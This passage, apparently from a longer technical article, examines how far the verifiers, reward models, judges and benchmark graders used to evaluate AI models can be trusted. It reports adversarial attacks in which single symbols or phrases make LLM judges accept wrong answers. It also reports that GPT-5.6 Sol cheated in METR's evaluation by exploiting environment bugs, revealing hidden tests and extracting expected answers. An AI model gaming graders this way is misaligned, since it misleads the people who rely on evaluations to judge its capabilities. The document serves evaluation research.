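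The gap can be large. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, cites a test in which the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers, though it rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers were artificially corrupted versions of other answers, and nobody had designed them to get past this model. Other work in the review did look for weaknesses:

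- A single symbol or a generic opening phrase got Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time.
- Researchers who searched a judge's own output distribution for effective tokens pushed false acceptance above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.
- When they appended more realistic tokens, the rate was 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

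A useful test of false acceptance includes provers that try to get accepted, as in Anil and colleagues' attacks on frozen verifiers. The tester should measure the success of the chosen attacks on new false claims, because an attack may have looked best in the search partly by luck. If an attacker tries 50 phrases on the same 100 wrong answers, and each phrase has a true success rate of 10%, the best one will probably appear to work about 17% of the time. The tester should also report the limit on the attackers' effort, such as the number of training steps in Kirchner and colleagues' attacks, since an attack that fails after an hour may succeed after a week.

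### What a number of trials can establish

Suppose a verifier accepts none of n false claims. If its true rate of false acceptance on such claims were p, the chance of this clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, it is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A rate of 1% or more would thus produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general the bound is close to 3/n:

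| Trials without a false acceptance | Upper bound on the rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One false acceptance in 300 trials raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

Small tests give only rough estimates of a verifier's error rates. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that its checking agent found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs and passed 8 of 11 valid ones. These results are compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to 26% and a false rejection rate between 6% and 61%. (The paper calls accepting an invalid proof a "false negative", the reverse of the usual term.) The three valid proofs that the agent didn't pass relied on unstated conventions. One divided by numbers that the stated assumptions allowed to be zero, so a strict reader could defend the agent's objection.

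The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Ten faulty solutions to each of 30 problems make 300 trials, but if the verifier's mistakes depend mainly on the problem, these trials provide little more information than 30 independent ones, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 1%.

Even a large, independent sample bounds the false acceptance rate only for the source it came from. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tests a language model that compares answers with an answer key, using separately constructed right and wrong cases. For one competition with integer answers, the wrong cases are 30 unrelated answers, 30 that are off by one and 30 empty ones. Rejecting all 90 would bound the rate at 3.3% for this mixture. For a prover that always sends off-by-one answers, only those 30 cases would count, and the bound would be 9.5%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as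 Interactive Proof* found 18 acceptances in 198 runs with its more strategic prover, which puts the rate below about 13%, but only for the instructions that prover was given.

If 300 independent runs of an attack all fail to find a false proof, the tester learns that this attack, with this budget, succeeds less than about 1% of the time. Only a proof of soundness limits s, because it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of. For 24 rounds of the graph protocol, a short proof bounds the soundness error at 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 17 million. Reaching the same figure by testing would take about 50 million trials with no false acceptances, and the result would hold for just one prover. Tests are still useful for a verifier with a soundness proof, because the proof covers the protocol, but the program that runs it may contain a bug.

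### When the evaluator is learned too

A weak test can make a model look more capable than it is. In *Pseudointelligence*, Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) define a model's capability relative to whoever or whatever tests it, an idea they borrow from pseudorandomness in cryptography. A coin toss is random enough for someone watching with the naked eye, but not for someone with sensors and a computer fast enough to predict how the coin will land. Whether a sequence counts as random therefore depends on the observer, and Murty and colleagues argue that the same is true of intelligence.

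Their formal setting has these parts:

- A capability is a distribution D over questions and acceptable answers. It serves as the ground truth.
- An evaluator e sends questions to a respondent, which is either the model g or D itself. It may choose each question in the light of earlier answers. At the end it accepts if it takes the respondent for the ground truth.
- The distinction measures how well e tells the two apart:

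dist_e(g, D) = | Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts D] |.

If e accepts the ground truth 95% of the time and the model 60% of the time, the distinction is 0.35. It works like Youden's index J, where the ground truth supplies the right answers and the model supplies the suspect ones.

Both g and e come out of training. One learner produces g from a sample of D, and a second learner produces e from a separate sample. The first learner is pseudointelligent with respect to a class of evaluators and a set of capabilities if, for every D in the set and every ε and δ between 0 and 1,

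Pr[ dist_e(g, D) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over both samples and all the randomness in training and questioning. The sample sizes may depend on ε and δ.

An evaluator that accepts everything has a distinction of zero for every model, so every model would pass its test. Murty and colleagues conclude that a claim about a model's abilities means little unless it specifies the evaluator and its resources, including the number of examples it learned from and its computing power. They also argue that evaluators should get more resources as models do. Requiring separate samples rules out the common shortcut of turning the finished model into its own evaluator. A model that has learned that 7 · 8 = 54, for example, would mark its own answer of 54 as correct.

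A static benchmark is a very simple evaluator in this framework. It stores a sample of questions with their answers, picks one question at random, and accepts if the reply matches the stored answer. If every question has only one right answer, the benchmark always accepts the ground truth, and the distinction between the ground truth and a model that scores 95% is 0.05. But the distinction is zero for a model that has memorized the same questions and answers, even if that model fails on all others. A model can also pass by using simple shortcuts that happen to give the right answers. Some benchmark designers collect questions that an existing model gets wrong, which makes the test harder, but these questions target that model's weaknesses and may miss those of the next model.

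The framework gives no bounds on how many examples an evaluator needs to keep up with a given model. Murty and colleagues leave these to future work.

### Graders of coding and agent benchmarks

The grader of a coding benchmark is a hand-written verifier, and the model under test is its prover. If the model really solves a share a of the tasks, its expected score is

a · TPR + (1 − a) · FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the grader's acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions. Suppose the score is 70% and the grader accepts 85% of right solutions. If it accepts 5% of wrong ones, the model solved about 81% of the tasks. If the model has found ways to get 50% of its wrong solutions accepted, it solved only about 57%. This is the same correction that Cai and colleagues applied to rewards, and it requires error rates measured on this particular model's solutions.

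SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a bug report or feature request and changes the code. The grader then runs tests that the model hasn't seen, some for the requested change and some to check that everything else still works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

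- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details of implementation that the description didn't mention. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional behaviour. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

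These are failures of completeness, since a programmer who does exactly what the description asks may still fail. OpenAI blames the tests in its summary but "test design and/or problem description" in its detailed account. The verifier is at fault either way, because an honest prover cannot know what would pass.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were selected because a model had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 unaudited problems could contain more. A model that solved every problem as described but was marked wrong on all 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there may have been little room left for real improvement. The selection also made the audit a poor way to find false acceptances, which would occur mostly among problems that models appear to solve. Epoch AI, a research organization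 that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

False rejections also changed what the benchmark measured. When a grader rejects correct solutions that differ from the original, models that have memorized the original gain an advantage over models that only program well. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the name from the project's release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for at least some tasks.

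METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had trouble with false acceptance when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task didn't allow. In one case it packaged code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more of this cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimate depends on how METR counts those attempts:

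| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

A time horizon has no upper limit, unlike a score on a fixed set of tasks, which can't exceed 100% however much a model cheats. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. If a model appears to pass most of the longest ones, evaluators have to extrapolate beyond the data to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several long tasks.

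METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest, 11.3 hours, depends on a second verifier, METR's own detection of cheating, which can also make mistakes. The figure is too high if some cheating went undetected, and too low if the model would have solved some of the tasks honestly had it not cheated. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions may affect how often a model cheats. The grader's rate of false acceptance therefore depends on the model and instructions as well as the grader, and a grader that worked well for earlier models can fail with a new one.

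### Benchmarks of mathematical verifiers

*Hard2Verify* is one of the few benchmarks that report both error rates. Its 80 problems come from recent contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling each of the 1,860 steps. A step counts as faulty if it contains a mistake or builds on an earlier one, and a solution counts as correct only if every step is correct.

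The results date from October 2025 and cover 29 verifiers. GPT-5 did best. The share of faulty solutions accepted was 9.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20.3% for the open model gpt-oss-120B and 41.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Weaker verifiers mostly failed by accepting nearly everything. A verifier can also reject a faulty solution for the wrong reason, for example by objecting to a correct step. When Pandit and colleagues asked for the first faulty step, GPT-5 identified it in only 62.7% of faulty solutions.

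A majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly improved its results, but letting it reason for longer helped a lot. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking steps is a sequential task, so several rushed attempts can't replace a longer one. Another possible explanation is that the model repeats its errors from run to run, so voting doesn't remove them.

The provers in *Hard2Verify* were trying to solve the problems, so its false acceptance rate measures how often a verifier accepts honest mistakes by three models. Of the three, Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes were the easiest to catch and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the hardest.

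Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted subtle errors that should lower the grade by a certain number of points. This gave 48 solutions with grades from 0 to 7. Their main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and which penalizes large differences in grade more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76. Language models stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them.

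Kappa combines both kinds of error. Ospanov and colleagues also report the average difference from the experts' grades, which shows whether a grader tends to be lenient or harsh but not how often it makes each kind of error. With majority voting and the standard prompt, Kimi-K2.5 gave an average of 2.15 points too many and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.62 too few. A grader that gave two points too many to faulty proofs and two too few to good ones could have an average difference of zero. People planted the errors without responding to any particular grader's verdicts. The 48 solutions are also far from independent because they cover only six problems.

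Neither benchmark comes close to measuring soundness, because their provers don't adapt to the verifier. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by fixing a verifier with known guarantees and testing the provers instead. Its benchmark, Merlin-Bench, has 100 tasks. In 36, the agent submits a written proof; in 40, it takes part in a multi-round protocol, such as graph non-isomorphism, sum-check or GKR; and in 24, it has to satisfy Lean or one of two other formal checkers.

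For the 40 interactive tasks, Shu and colleagues prove a soundness error below 2⁻²³ against every prover. Five of the six protocols have perfect completeness, and the sixth rejects an honest prover with probability below 10⁻¹⁰, so a rejection is almost never due to bad luck in the verifier's random choices. An agent may still be rejected for running out of time, because each agent gets a single ten-minute attempt and the completeness theorem assumes a prover that finishes in time.

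GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 of the 100 tasks, Claude 5 Opus 59 and Kimi K3 22. These scores are for whole agents, including the software around the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, passed 36 tasks with one such program and 32 with another. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 24 of the 40 interactive tasks. In eight others it identified the right method but failed for reasons that included mistakes in following the protocol.
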